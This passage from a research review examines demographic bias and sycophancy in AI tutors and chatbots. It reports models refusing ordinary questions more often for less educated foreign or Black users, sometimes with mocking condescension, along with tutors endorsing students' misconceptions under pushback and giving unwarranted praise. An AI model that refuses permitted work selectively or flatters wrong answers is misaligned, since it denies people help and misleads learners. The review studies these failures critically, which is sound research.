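These averages would be above zero even for a perfectly impartial tutor, because they ignore the signs of the gaps, so gaps in opposite directions can't cancel out. If the scores differ on *n* questions and chance alone decides the direction, the size of *r* averages roughly 0.92/√*n*, which is 0.03 for 900 questions, 0.08 for 150 and 0.13 for 50. The tables don't list how many questions differed, but the number is probably lowest where the gaps look largest. Physics and chemistry had fewer questions than maths, and the judge rated tone and recognition only after a student's mistake. The study also had only one dialogue for each combination of tutor, question and label, and no irrelevant label for comparison.

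The published confidence intervals don't help much here, because their width depends only on the size of the effect. In maths, an effect of 0.011 has the same interval for Llama, with 907 questions, as for GPT-5-mini, with 272, even though fewer questions should mean more uncertainty. Some gaps are still hard to explain by chance, such as DeepSeek's effect of −0.63 for first language on recognising mistakes in physics. An effect that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance unless the scores differed on only a few dozen questions.

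It is also unclear which groups the tutors taught better. The tables don't show which group's score Zhao and colleagues subtracted from the other's, so a negative number could mean that either group scored higher. If they subtracted in the same order throughout, the group that scored higher often differed between tutors. For immigration background in maths, the effect on scaffolding was +0.21 for Qwen and −0.26 for DeepSeek, so one of them gave more scaffolding to immigrants and the other gave more to native-born students. The results could also differ between measures for the same tutor. In physics, DeepSeek recognised one language group's mistakes less often but gave that group more scaffolding. These results don't support an overall claim that the tutors taught English speakers better or worse.

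### Are better tutors fairer?

Zhao and colleagues call capability and fairness "largely orthogonal", meaning mostly unrelated. Llama, which they regard as the weakest tutor, had the smallest average gap, 0.07. The other four averaged between 0.095 and 0.115, with no clear relation to ability. Zhao and colleagues also describe Llama as the smallest model, though Qwen and TutorRL are slightly smaller.

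The results suggest that a more capable tutor isn't automatically more even-handed, but five tutors are too few to rule out a link between capability and even-handedness. GPT-5-mini discussed fewer questions than the others, so chance probably affected its average more. Llama was the only tutor whose student was a copy of itself, and it may have been consistent simply because it used the label less.

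The comparison between Qwen and TutorRL is more informative, because TutorRL is Qwen after reinforcement learning that rewarded good teaching. The training raised the average gap for first language (0.09 to 0.15) but lowered it for family income (0.14 to 0.08), immigration background (0.11 to 0.06) and gender (0.12 to 0.09). It also shrank the gap in tone in physics and widened the gap in recognising mistakes. Zhao and colleagues conclude that such training redistributes bias rather than removing it. That seems right, although the overall average gap fell a little, from 0.113 to 0.095.

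### Names and mistaken beliefs

Another version of the test gave the tutor only the student's name: Michael, Jessica, Wei or Ji-Yoon. The average gap was 0.07 in maths and chemistry and 0.14 in physics, about as large overall as with explicit labels. Llama, which had been very consistent across labels, had the largest gap, 0.21 in physics, when the names differed in both gender and ethnicity. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a name alone can change the teaching. In *Marked Pedagogies*, by contrast, names affected essay comments less than labels did. But the averages for names and labels in the tutoring test would also be similar if much of both gaps were chance. And because the test used only one name for each group, a gap between Michael and Wei may be due to those two names rather than ethnicity.

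The last version was meant to separate the tutor's behaviour from the student's. Both models were given a gender for the student, and sometimes the two didn't match. For example, the tutor might be told it was teaching a boy while the simulated student was told to be a girl. In 11 of 15 combinations of tutor and subject, the gap between genders was larger when the information conflicted. For Qwen in maths, it rose from 0.07 to 0.24.

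As a simplified example, suppose that playing a girl raises a dialogue's score by 2 points, while a tutor's belief that it is teaching a girl lowers the score by 1. With matching information, girls score 1 point higher than boys. With conflicting information, a girl whom the tutor takes for a boy gains 2 points and a boy whom it takes for a girl loses 1, so the gap is 3 points. If only the student's role or only the tutor's belief mattered, the gap would be the same size in both cases. The result therefore suggests that both matter and partly offset each other, but it doesn't show that the tutor's belief matters more. The main test provides better evidence about the tutor because the student in it had no gender.

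### Choosing and writing explanations

Weissburg, Anand and colleagues (2024) had given models a simpler task in *LLMs are Biased Teachers*. Each model received one label for a student, such as "low-income" or "physically disabled", and either chose among ready-made explanations of different difficulty or wrote a new one. For the explanations that models wrote, the researchers estimated the school grade needed to follow them, using readability formulas based mainly on word and sentence length. The study covered nine models and 27 labels, though not every model did every task.

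Weissburg and colleagues standardised the results within each category, such as income:

*Z* = (average level for a group − average of all groups in the category) / standard deviation across those groups.

*Mean Absolute Bias* is the average of the *Z* values, ignoring their signs, and *Maximum Difference Bias* is the highest *Z* minus the lowest. Suppose a model picks explanations that average level 2 for low-income students, 3 for middle-income students and 4 for high-income students. The *Z* values are −1.22, 0 and 1.22, so Mean Absolute Bias is 0.82 and Maximum Difference Bias is 2.45. Averages of 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1 would give the same scores, because the formula as printed divides by the spread between the groups. The scores don't show how large the gap between groups is.

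On these measures, bias was highest for income and disability and lowest for gender and race. The direction of the bias depended on the task. When GPT-4o chose among news articles, it gave students with a physical disability harder texts than it gave students without one, but when it wrote explanations, it wrote simpler ones for them. GPT-4o also changed the content of its explanations, using apples and oranges to explain exchange rates to a low-income student and suggesting that a high-income student might be involved in international business. Llama 3.1 405B refused to choose a text for Black and Native American students more than 90 per cent of the time, but did so less than 20 per cent of the time for everyone else. The refusals may come from training against racial bias, but they still leave students without an explanation.

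In *Compounding Disadvantage*, Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026) gave four models detailed profiles of American and Indian students, asked for explanations of maths and science problems, and compared the grade levels of the explanations. Income made a significant difference for every model. For problems from India's engineering entrance exam, GPT-4o-mini's explanations averaged grade 11.2 for high-income American students and 10.6 for low-income ones. Its explanations for American students with a disability were about three-quarters of a grade simpler than for those without. Race and caste mostly had no significant effect on their own. The gap reached 2.55 grades between the most and least privileged profiles, which differed in many ways at once.

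A simpler explanation isn't necessarily worse, and the formulas don't measure whether it still covers the physics. Gupta and colleagues accept that simpler English might help students who went to school in Hindi, but object that the models inferred weak English from the label without evidence. That objection is stronger for income, which is a poor guide to how well a particular student understands circuits. However, the prompts partly invited such guesses, as in the essay study. Weissburg and colleagues told models to choose "based on your estimation of their abilities".

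### Marking an answer right or wrong

In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025) show how much the choice of task can matter. They first assigned four models personas, such as "You are a female", and gave them 1,800 multiple-choice questions. Of 720 comparisons between personas, only 5 were statistically significant, and 2 remained so after a correction for the number of tests. At the usual one-in-twenty threshold, chance alone could have produced about 36.

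In the next test, the prompt described the user as male or female, gave the user's answer and asked the model whether it was correct. There were more significant differences than in the previous test, and in all of them the models accepted women's answers more often than men's, even when the answers were wrong. A girl using such a tutor would be told that a wrong answer was correct more often than a boy would. Sorokovikova and colleagues suggest that the models may be more agreeable toward groups that usually face stereotypes, as a side effect of poor training against bias.

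The two tests differ in both the task and whose identity varies, so we can't tell which one caused the different results. Still, the results mean that a model's steady score on a knowledge test is no evidence that it will judge everyone's answers alike. When users asked for advice on salary negotiations, the same models often suggested substantially lower opening demands to women than to men, so the lenient grading doesn't amount to general favouritism toward women.

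### What happens to real students

None of these studies included a real student. Zhao and colleagues used a simulated one partly for ethical reasons, because testing for biased teaching might expose real children to it. But in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared simulated students with real ones in maths tutoring and found that models imitate students poorly when they are only prompted to act like one. Further training helped, but only to a limited extent. A real student might ask for a harder problem, or give up after a blunt correction that a simulated one would ignore. A simulated student also retains nothing for a later exam, so the gaps in *EduFair-Bench* can't be converted into differences in how much real students learn.

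Trials that measure learning in real students have produced mixed results. *One Click Away* reports a two-year experiment in 18 Tennessee middle schools with Khanmigo, the AI tutor of the education nonprofit Khan Academy. The researchers had set Khanmigo to coach students rather than give answers. Access to Khan Academy with this tutor raised maths achievement by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, a small gain.

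In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 30 University of Maryland instructors, with 2,379 students between them, to teach with or without a GPT-4o tutor that drew on their course materials. Among sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and participation in online course activities, such as discussions and quizzes, by 0.90 standard deviations. In about 74 per cent of requests, students asked the tutor for information, explanations or solutions, and in fewer than 1 per cent they asked for feedback on their own work.

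The estimated losses in grades were more than twice as large for first-generation students (those whose parents didn't go to college) as for other students. Liu and colleagues found little other evidence that the effects differed between groups, so this difference needs confirmation. The trial compared grades with and without the tutor, not the tutor's replies to different students, so the difference also isn't evidence of a stance. The tutor may have answered everyone the same way. If first-generation students depend more on discussions and contact with instructors, a tool that draws all students away from these would still hurt them more.

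## How does a model form a picture of its user, and does it treat people differently outside the classroom?

In most of the classroom studies, researchers told the model something about the student. Outside the classroom, people rarely describe themselves to the model. They ask about a symptom, a lease or a job offer, and the model has to form any picture of them from whatever else is in its input. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) took a question about unexplained weight loss and signalled in four ways that the user was Black. One version included a stored memory note that stated the user's race. Another included a note that gave only the name Tyrone. A third phrased the question in African American English. The fourth placed the question after an earlier chat in which a Black man had asked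 about converting a Cadillac to electric power.

Stored memory makes such cues last longer. ChatGPT, for example, stores facts about its users, so a detail that someone mentions in March can affect an answer in June.

### Looking for the picture inside the model

A model represents each piece of a text as a long list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train on these numbers. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability, for example that the user is female. If the probe is accurate on conversations it wasn't trained on, the numbers contain information about the user's gender.

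Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained such probes on Llama 2 Chat 13B, an open model from Meta. To get conversations with users whose traits they knew, they had language models write 13,900 conversations with imaginary users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. They added a sentence such as "I think the gender of this user is" to each conversation and read the model's state at that point. On new conversations, the best probes identified gender correctly 94 per cent of the time and age 98 per cent of the time. Probes that read the state without the added sentence did almost as well.

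The researchers then changed the model's internal state by pushing its numbers in the direction that a probe associated with, for example, high socioeconomic status. They had the model answer 30 questions for each trait. GPT-4 compared the replies under opposite settings and matched 93 to 100 per cent of the pairs to the right settings. Some of the differences were worse than a change of tone. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the model suggested both direct and connecting flights before the change, but said there were no direct flights when the user was set to low socioeconomic status.

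The accuracy of the probes is weaker evidence than it looks. The imaginary users were written to display their traits, so a program that only looked at their words could probably guess them too. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore proposes measuring a probe against a floor and a ceiling:

*U* = (*R* − *F*) / (*C* − *F*),

where *R* is the probe's score, *F* is the best score from simple features of the input, such as its wording, and *C* is the best score that anyone could get from the whole input. Suppose wording alone identifies gender in 90 per cent of conversations and a perfect reader would manage 98. A probe that scores 94 then has a *U* of one half, and a probe that scores 90 has a *U* of zero, however impressive 90 per cent sounds. Garg re-examined four influential probing studies, including the one by Chen and colleagues, against a floor computed from the text alone. Some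 of their claims held up, while the text itself largely explained others.

Chen and colleagues thought the probes' higher accuracy in later layers suggested that they weren't just picking up the raw text, but accuracy would also rise if later layers simply gathered the words of the conversation in one place. The experiment that changed the model's internal states is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the probes' accuracy. It shows that the model's answers can depend on information about the user, but not how much they do in an ordinary conversation, where nobody changes those states.

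Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, largely avoided the problem of wording by training and testing their probes on different material. They trained the probes only on introductions, such as "Hello I am a 16-year-old", and on greetings that gave no information about the user. They then tested the probes on conversations in which simulated users never mentioned their age, gender or race, but asked about things that people associate with a group, such as miso soup or beer. The race probe's training data didn't mention soup, so if the probe classified a user who asked about miso soup as Asian, the model's state was presumably similar to its state after a user had said "I am Asian".

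This happened often in some models. For Google's Gemma 2 9B, the probe classified the user as Asian in 98.8 per cent of conversations about stereotypically Asian topics and 7.4 per cent of those about neutral topics. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 24.6 per cent and zero. The models almost never revealed such a guess when the user asked directly. But when one user asked Llama for a story about attending a festival "from my culture", it wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. Stereotypes could also outweigh what users said about themselves. When users stated their gender and then discussed interests associated with another, the probe for Llama gave the wrong gender in up to 38.6 per cent of cases.

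Real conversations evidently give a model far fewer hints about its user than six rounds of stereotypes do. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) asked Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model, to guess users' traits from PRISM, a collection of 8,011 chats between people from 75 countries and various language models. Kimi did better than always guessing the most common group when the trait was gender or English proficiency, but not when it was age, education, marital status, ethnicity or religion. Probes on two smaller models did better than chance but performed poorly.

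A bad guess can still matter if a product stores it. *DAIQ* (2025), an audit of how models infer a user's traits from a single question, warns that other systems may store these guesses in hidden profiles that users can't inspect or correct.

### Why would a user's traits change the answer?

Models probably learn to treat users differently partly from their training text. People write differently to children and to colleagues, and they underrate some speakers. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2026) cites research in which native English speakers perceived non-native speakers as less educated, intelligent, competent and trustworthy. A model that learns to predict how people reply to one another could easily learn some of these patterns.

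Training on human preferences could add to the effect. Raters who know little about a topic probably prefer answers that agree with what they already believe. If their questions also reveal how little they know, the model can learn to give less accurate answers to people who seem uneducated. Poole-Dayan and colleagues take this argument from earlier work and add that training may also reward a model for withholding an answer from someone it might mislead.

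A model may also respond to a stated fact as if the user had asked it to take that fact into account. If someone writes, "I'm 62. Should I see a doctor about this cough?", the age probably matters. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) suggests that models do the same when the fact is irrelevant. The study tested seven models on eight tasks with cues to gender, ethnicity and age, giving 24 combinations of task and trait. Replies differed significantly between groups in 20 of the 24 when users stated the trait in their own message, and in 1 when the only cue was a name in the system prompt.

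This contrast fits the idea that models treat stated facts as relevant. But a name is a weak hint, and the models may simply have missed it. A model might also both use a fact because the user mentioned it and use it in a stereotyped way because of the text it learned from. The essay prompts in *Marked Pedagogies*, which asked for comments suited to the student's needs, may have led models to do both.

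### Worse answers to the same question

Factual questions are a clear test because the right answer is the same for everyone. Poole-Dayan and colleagues gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B multiple-choice questions, 1,000 from science exams (SciQ) and 817 about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). Each question came either alone or after a short, unrelated first-person biography. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four biographies. Within each country, the two biographies had very similar wording and the same hobbies, and differed only in education.

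| Model and test | No biography | American, more educated | American, less educated | Iranian, more educated | Iranian, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, science | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| GPT-4, misconceptions | 81.0 | 79.9 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus, science | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus, misconceptions | 78.2 | 76.5 | 74.1 | 77.4 | 66.2 |
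| Llama 3 8B, science | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, misconceptions | 44.1 | 48.5 | 45.7 | 48.4 | 50.1 |

Claude's accuracy on science fell by 26 points when the biography described a less educated Iranian, though it answered nearly all of the same questions correctly without a biography. Neither trait alone had nearly as large an effect. GPT-4's accuracy hardly changed, but with another set of biographies of less educated people, its accuracy on science fell by two or three points, a small but statistically significant drop. Llama's results look less like a stance toward particular users, because its accuracy on science fell sharply even for the educated American and its accuracy on misconceptions mostly rose. The extra text may simply have disrupted its answers.

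Refusals followed a similar pattern. Across all experiments, Claude refused to answer 10.9 per cent of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.61 per cent with no biography and 3.01 per cent for less educated Americans. GPT-4 refused less than 0.2 per cent of questions in every condition. Claude sometimes explained that, given the user's background, it didn't want to guess and possibly mislead them, but then answered the same question for someone else. With less educated users from Iran or Russia, it avoided topics including nuclear power, anatomy, drugs and the attacks of 11 September 2001.

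The researchers also read the refusals and found condescending, patronising or mocking language in 43.74 per cent of Claude's refusals to less educated users. The figure was under 1 per cent for highly educated users and for the other models. Very roughly, one in twenty of Claude's replies to less educated foreign users was a condescending refusal. One reply began, "Well shucks", and expressed amazement at the user's big scientific words. This is plainly a stance toward the user, because the wording itself shows them what kind of person they are assumed to be.

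However, the biographies probably exaggerated the problem. GPT-4 wrote several of them when asked for someone "very uneducated" who "speaks poor English", and they were close to caricatures. Some of Claude's mockery imitated their style, so the mockery was partly an extreme form of mirroring. Few people would put such a biography before a science question, although a memory feature might add a milder one without their noticing.

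All three models date from 2024, and more recent evidence concerns how people write. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) turned real requests for writing help into 190,911 versions of varying fluency in English and compared the replies of 34 open-weight models. The models mirrored the vocabulary and rhetoric of the requests but not their misspellings, and they gave substantially worse replies to the least fluent requests than to the most fluent ones. This may be because unclear requests contain less information, not because the models make assumptions about the writer, but either way people who write less fluently in a second language get worse replies.

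### Advice on health, law and money

Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, tested whether an earlier conversation could affect advice on an unrelated matter. They placed each of the PRISM chats before questions about medical care, legal rights, government benefits, politically charged facts and starting salaries. The answers shouldn't depend on the user's identity. A doctor had checked the medical questions, and the salary questions listed the applicant's qualifications. The researchers then compared the answers by the real users' gender, ethnicity, age and other traits.

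Both models tested, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B, were sensitive to these traits. Llama answered nearly half of the medical questions differently when given a Black user's chat rather than a white user's. On average, Black users were more likely to be advised to see a doctor. The models recommended lower salaries to people who weren't white, and higher salaries to women than to men. They also adapted their political answers to the user's age.

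"Sensitive" here means only that the difference was statistically significant, and with thousands of chats, even a tiny difference can be significant. Kearney and colleagues measured the overall effects in log-odds, and the effects they plotted for gender and ethnicity were about 0.1 at most. A change of 0.1 would raise a 50 per cent chance of "yes" to 52.5 per cent. They had also selected the medical and legal questions on which each model was least certain, so these answers were the easiest to change.

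In their 2026 study, Neplenbroek and colleagues repeated much of this test with three other models, including Qwen3.6 27B, and a second collection of chats. They counted the answers users would see, whereas the earlier test used the probabilities behind them. Where recommended salaries differed significantly between groups, the gap between the highest and lowest group averaged $360 and never exceeded $571. In the other areas, at most 2.5 answers out of 50 differed. By contrast, the recommended salary could vary by as much as $20,000 from one chat to another.

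Most of that variation came from the topic of the chat. People who had talked about luxury travel got higher salary recommendations, and people who had mentioned a tight budget or a job search got lower ones. In Gemma 3 12B, recommendations for two users who had discussed different topics differed by $1,678 on average if the users belonged to the same demographic group, and by $1,681 if they didn't, which is $3 more. For two users who had discussed the same topic, the figures were $1,494 and $1,508, a difference of $14.

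Groups differ in what they talk about, so topics can produce gaps between groups even if the model infers nothing about anyone's identity. Younger people, for example, discussed job searches more often, which helps explain why they received slightly lower recommendations. But when Neplenbroek and colleagues added topic to their statistical model, the influence of the demographic traits fell by only about 14 per cent, so topic explains just part of what was already a small effect. The models may also have formed a different picture of these users from the one the researchers were looking for. For example, a model might take someone who asks about luxury hotels to be rich, and therefore suggest that they ask for more money.

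OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, first published in 2024, used data that outsiders lack to study how users' names affect replies. It covers six of the company's models and 66 tasks that people bring to ChatGPT. The names suggested different genders and races, and a language model searched the replies in millions of interactions for harmful stereotypes. Human annotators supported its ratings. According to The Decoder's summary, *OpenAI says ChatGPT has much less gender bias than all of us*, the overall quality of replies was the same for all groups, and the small effects of names showed mainly in creative writing. Users with female-sounding names got stories with more female main characters and more emotion, while users with male-sounding names got slightly darker stories.

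The study also found that reinforcement learning after the initial training reduced these biases significantly. This is evidence against blaming preference training for every difference in how models treat users, though a method that reduces stereotypes in stories could still encourage condescension in answers to science questions. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* acknowledges that many people never share their name and that other information probably matters too.

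### The same group, different results

Researchers who audit models using only names assume that a name can stand in for other signs of a person's identity. Tonneau and colleagues tested this assumption with 14.8 million prompts that applied their four cues to questions about health, salary and law. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which has since had several successors.

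For each question, the researchers measured how much a cue changed the answer compared with no cue, then checked whether different cues changed the same answers in the same way. A correlation of 1 means two cues have the same pattern of effects. The effects of Black names from different lists correlated at about 0.99, and those of names and stated labels at about 0.84. The effects of African American English correlated with those of the other cues at only about 0.49. The type of cue also mattered more than the group. Replies to Black and white users with the same type of cue correlated at 0.98, while replies to the same group with different cues correlated at 0.66.

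The correlation of 0.98 may overstate how similar the groups are. Adding any memory note to a question can change the answer, and this effect is the same for both groups, so it raises the correlation. Comparing Black and white users directly, as in a counterfactual audit, removes this shared effect, but the results still depended on the cue. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, Black users got better outcomes than white users with at least one cue and worse outcomes with another, by more than chance would explain. The same was true of men and women. For race, a test with a single cue would have contradicted the result from most cues about a third of the time.

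The answers Weeber and colleagues got with different cues correlated at 0.91 or more, but this is less reassuring than it looks, because they correlated the answers themselves, while Tonneau and colleagues correlated the *changes* in the answers. Some questions get a "yes" almost regardless of who asks, and this alone makes the answers correlate strongly. When Weeber and colleagues compared groups, the results depended on the cue. Real chat histories produced significant differences between groups in 9 of the 24 combinations of task and trait, and another cue produced the same differences in only 2 of those 9. The models recommended salaries up to $5,000 higher to older people, but only if they stated their age.

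Two studies from 2024 found bias against people who write in African American English. Fleisig and colleagues reported in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* that ChatGPT's replies to varieties such as Nigerian and African American English contained more stereotypes and condescension than its replies to standard American English. Hofmann and colleagues found that models said positive things about African Americans when a prompt mentioned race, but made harsher judgements about people who wrote in African American English.

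Haq and Saldías (2026) found in *Dialect vs Demographics* that telling a model one's race could be a disadvantage. They asked Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B to complete 2,219 sentences from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. Some requests began with "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive", or the same with "White" or "Singaporean". Others had no introduction but phrased the instruction in African American English or in Singlish, the informal English of Singapore. Qwen never refused, but Gemma was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse users who claimed to be Black than those who claimed to be white. The difference almost disappeared when the instruction was in African American English instead.

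Haq and Saldías conclude that stating a race activates safety filters and that writing in dialect bypasses them. Their own counts make this doubtful. Of the 1,743 refusals, only 38 cited a policy or something similar. In the rest, Gemma did things like ask for the full prompt, which looks more like confusion about an unfinished sentence. It did this 630 times when the user claimed to be Black and 95 times with a plain request in standard English. The published totals leave 848 cases for the white and Singaporean introductions together, an average of 424 each. So any introduction seems to have made Gemma much more likely to respond this way, and claiming to be Black made it more likely still. The study also used only one sentence for each dialect, and "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this" is a poor sample of how Black Americans write to a chatbot.

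### Is there a stance toward a group?

If a model had a stance toward Black users as such, a label, a name and a dialect should all shift its replies in the same direction, at least when the model infers the user's race from them. Often it doesn't seem to make that inference. In tests by Tonneau and colleagues, GPT-5.2 guessed that the user was Black in 99 per cent of cases with a stated label, but in 9 to 36 per cent with Black names, about 10 per cent with dialect and under 2 per cent with real chats. So when a chat history has no effect on the replies, the model may treat users the same regardless of race, or it may not have inferred the user's race.

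There is some evidence that models respond to the group they think a user belongs to, and some that they respond directly to the user's language. Across all the cues, GPT-5.2 recommended salaries about $1,240 higher when it guessed that a user was Black than when it guessed that the user was white, while the race that the cue was meant to suggest made no significant difference. That looks like a response to the group itself, though the regression can't fully separate the guess from the words that led to it. OLMo never guessed that a speaker of African American English was Black, yet dialect changed its answers more than any other model's, so it must have been responding to the language.

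A claim about a model's stance should therefore specify the cue as well as the group. The comments in *Marked Pedagogies* support a claim about students whom a prompt describes as Black. They don't show how the same models would respond to a Black student who only pasted in an essay, and names had weaker effects in that study, which is a reason for caution. The instability also doesn't excuse any particular reply. A condescending refusal expresses a stance toward the person who reads it, whether a label, a spelling mistake or a conversation about budget hotels triggered it.

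How a model gets information about a student therefore matters for schools. A learning platform that passes on "English learner" from a student's record gives the model an explicit label, the kind of cue that most reliably changes replies. If the student uses an ordinary chatbot at home, the model may get no label, but the results of Zhou and colleagues suggest that the way she writes English can also lower the quality of the reply.

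## Do models flatter students instead of correcting them?

A model that treats all students alike can still serve them badly if it is too agreeable. *Beyond Score Accuracy* (Zhao, Jiao and Xu, 2026) compared comments by university instructors and three models on 3,041 answers from real computer science assessments in Spain. On answers that instructors had scored 0 to 2 out of 10, 47 to 57 per cent of the models' comments contained praise, compared with 22.6 per cent of the instructors'. The instructors pointed out a misconception in 31.5 per cent of their comments on these answers, while the models did so in 5 to 7 per cent of theirs.

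The models' marks agreed fairly well with the instructors' (the correlation was about 0.8), so they separated weak answers from strong ones, but the tone of the models' comments hardly varied between the two. However, the researchers identified praise by searching for words such as "correctly", which can also appear in criticism. The models also suggested improvements in 60 to 77 per cent of their comments on the weakest answers, compared with 3.3 per cent for instructors, and a struggling student might well prefer a friendly suggestion to being told bluntly that the answer is wrong.

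Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery *sycophancy*. Suppose a student writes that heavy objects always fall faster than light ones. A model could agree with the wrong answer ("Yes, exactly"), validate the student's reaction without judging the answer ("I can see why you'd think that"), or praise the answer ("What an insightful observation"). These can occur separately or together, and a model can correct the physics while still calling the mistake insightful. Validation does little harm by itself, but it becomes a problem when it replaces the correction.

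### Agreeing with a wrong answer

*Check My Work?* (Arvin, 2025) measured how much a student's guess changes a model's answer. Five OpenAI models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. In the control condition, the student only asked for the right answer. In the others, the student first asked about one option ("Is it distance decay?") or mentioned two, and these options were sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

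The smallest model, GPT-4.1-nano, got 68 per cent right in the control condition. Its accuracy rose by up to 14.7 percentage points when the student mentioned the right answer and fell by up to 15 when the student mentioned only wrong ones. In 18.8 per cent of cases, it switched to an option the student had mentioned. GPT-4.1 did this in 6.2 per cent and the older GPT-4o in 4.4 per cent, so newer models weren't always more resistant. Switches to an option the student hadn't mentioned were rarer, at 1.7 to 2.8 per cent.

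Some movement toward a student's guess is reasonable, because the guess is evidence if students are right more often than chance. But some shifts were far larger than that evidence could justify. On one question, GPT-4.1-nano gave the correct option, B, a probability of 63.7 per cent. When the student asked whether the answer was C, the probability of B fell to 1 per cent and that of C rose to 98.9 per cent.

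It is less clear that the model was deferring to the student. Repeating an option in the prompt might itself make the model more likely to choose it, and the experiment never repeated an option without presenting it as a student's guess. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites research in which measured sycophancy changed substantially when the user's wording changed from a question to an assertion. Arvin's models also had to reply with a single letter, so they couldn't work through the problem first.

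The effect favours students who already know the answer. GPT-4.1-nano replies correctly about 83 per cent of the time when a student suggests the right option, but about 53 per cent of the time when the student suggests a wrong one. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) raises the same concern about feedback that depends on a learner's earlier answers. A counterfactual audit that varied only the student's identity would miss this inequality.

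A tutor also has to stand by a correction when the student disputes it. In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue that developers should test for this before a tutor reaches classrooms, and they built a benchmark, EduFrameTrap, from 360 common misconceptions in six subjects. In each dialogue, a simulated student states a misconception, the tutor replies, the student pushes back, and the tutor replies again. The student might defend a mistake about everyday motion with terms from relativity, say "my notes say I'm right", or plead "please don't tell me I'm wrong". The table shows how often the tutor's second reply endorsed the misconception or left it unclear whether the student was wrong.

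| Student's pressure | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced jargon | 7.7% | 17.9% |
| Appeal to notes or a teacher | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Plea for reassurance | 18.1% | 8.9% |
| All three | 14.2% | 14.0% |

The two tutors had nearly the same overall rate but different weaknesses. Claude was most likely to give in to jargon when the student sounded unsure (27.0 per cent, compared with 12.3 and 14.3 per cent at the two higher levels of confidence). GPT-5.2's rates varied little with the student's confidence.

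These rates depend heavily on who judged the replies. The same two models served as judges, and GPT-5.2 flagged none of its own replies as sycophantic. Kasneci and Kasneci reviewed the 530 replies on which the judges disagreed and labelled 520 of them sycophantic. They also checked 98 replies on which the judges agreed, and found 10 sycophantic ones that both had missed. If the judges missed the same share in the other replies they agreed on, the true rate would be nearly 23 per cent rather than 14. But independent teachers might label the replies differently, because a gentle correction can be hard to tell from a reply that politely gives in to the student.

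Kasneci and Kasneci consider several reasons for a tutor to give way. A student's notes may follow a convention that the teacher chose, and blunt correction can discourage some learners. Under their definition, a tutor can be warm, be cautious and follow course conventions, and it fails only if it stops correcting a misconception because the student pushed back. The distinction is sensible, but the benchmark provides no evidence on whether students leave these dialogues with lasting misconceptions.

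More recent results show that the problem varies widely between models. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) covers statics, the mechanics of structures at rest. In one test, a student insisted that their correct solution was wrong. Gemini 4 Argon confirmed the correct work 98.5 per cent of the time and GLM-5.3-Flash only 46.5 per cent. Some failures occurred because a model couldn't solve the problem, but the models differed more in resisting the student's doubts than in solving the problems without them. The best current models can evidently withstand such simple pressure, so a school's choice of model matters a great deal.

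### How much praise is too much?

*FIGS* (2026) points out that a test of this kind, which only checks whether an answer changes, will pass a correct answer that comes with unwarranted praise. It will also count a model as sycophantic for correcting its own mistake after a valid objection.

In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) propose SYPR, a measure of excessive praise that compares the praise in a reply with the praise the situation warrants. A language model checks whether each sentence of the reply praises the user as a person ("You're brilliant"), their process ("You thought this through carefully") or the outcome ("That's a strong argument"). It then rates the strength of the praise from 0 to 1, with "That's correct" near the bottom. Adding up the ratings for one kind of praise gives the observed praise of that kind, *P*.

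Warranted praise depends on the quality of the user's contribution, *V*, and the ability expected of that user, *E*. Both run from 0 to 1. A correct answer to a maths problem has a *V* of 1 and a wrong one a *V* of 0, while *E* is the score the user would be expected to get on such problems. The formula is

*W* = *α* · *σ*(*β*₀ + *β*₁(*V* − *E*)),

where *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The scale *α* sets the most praise that anything can warrant, the intercept *β*₀ sets how much is due for merely meeting expectations, and the slope *β*₁ sets how quickly warranted praise grows as the work exceeds them. Excess praise is

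*X* = max(0, *P* − *W*),

so too little praise never counts against a model. The final score is a weighted sum of the excess for the three kinds of praise.

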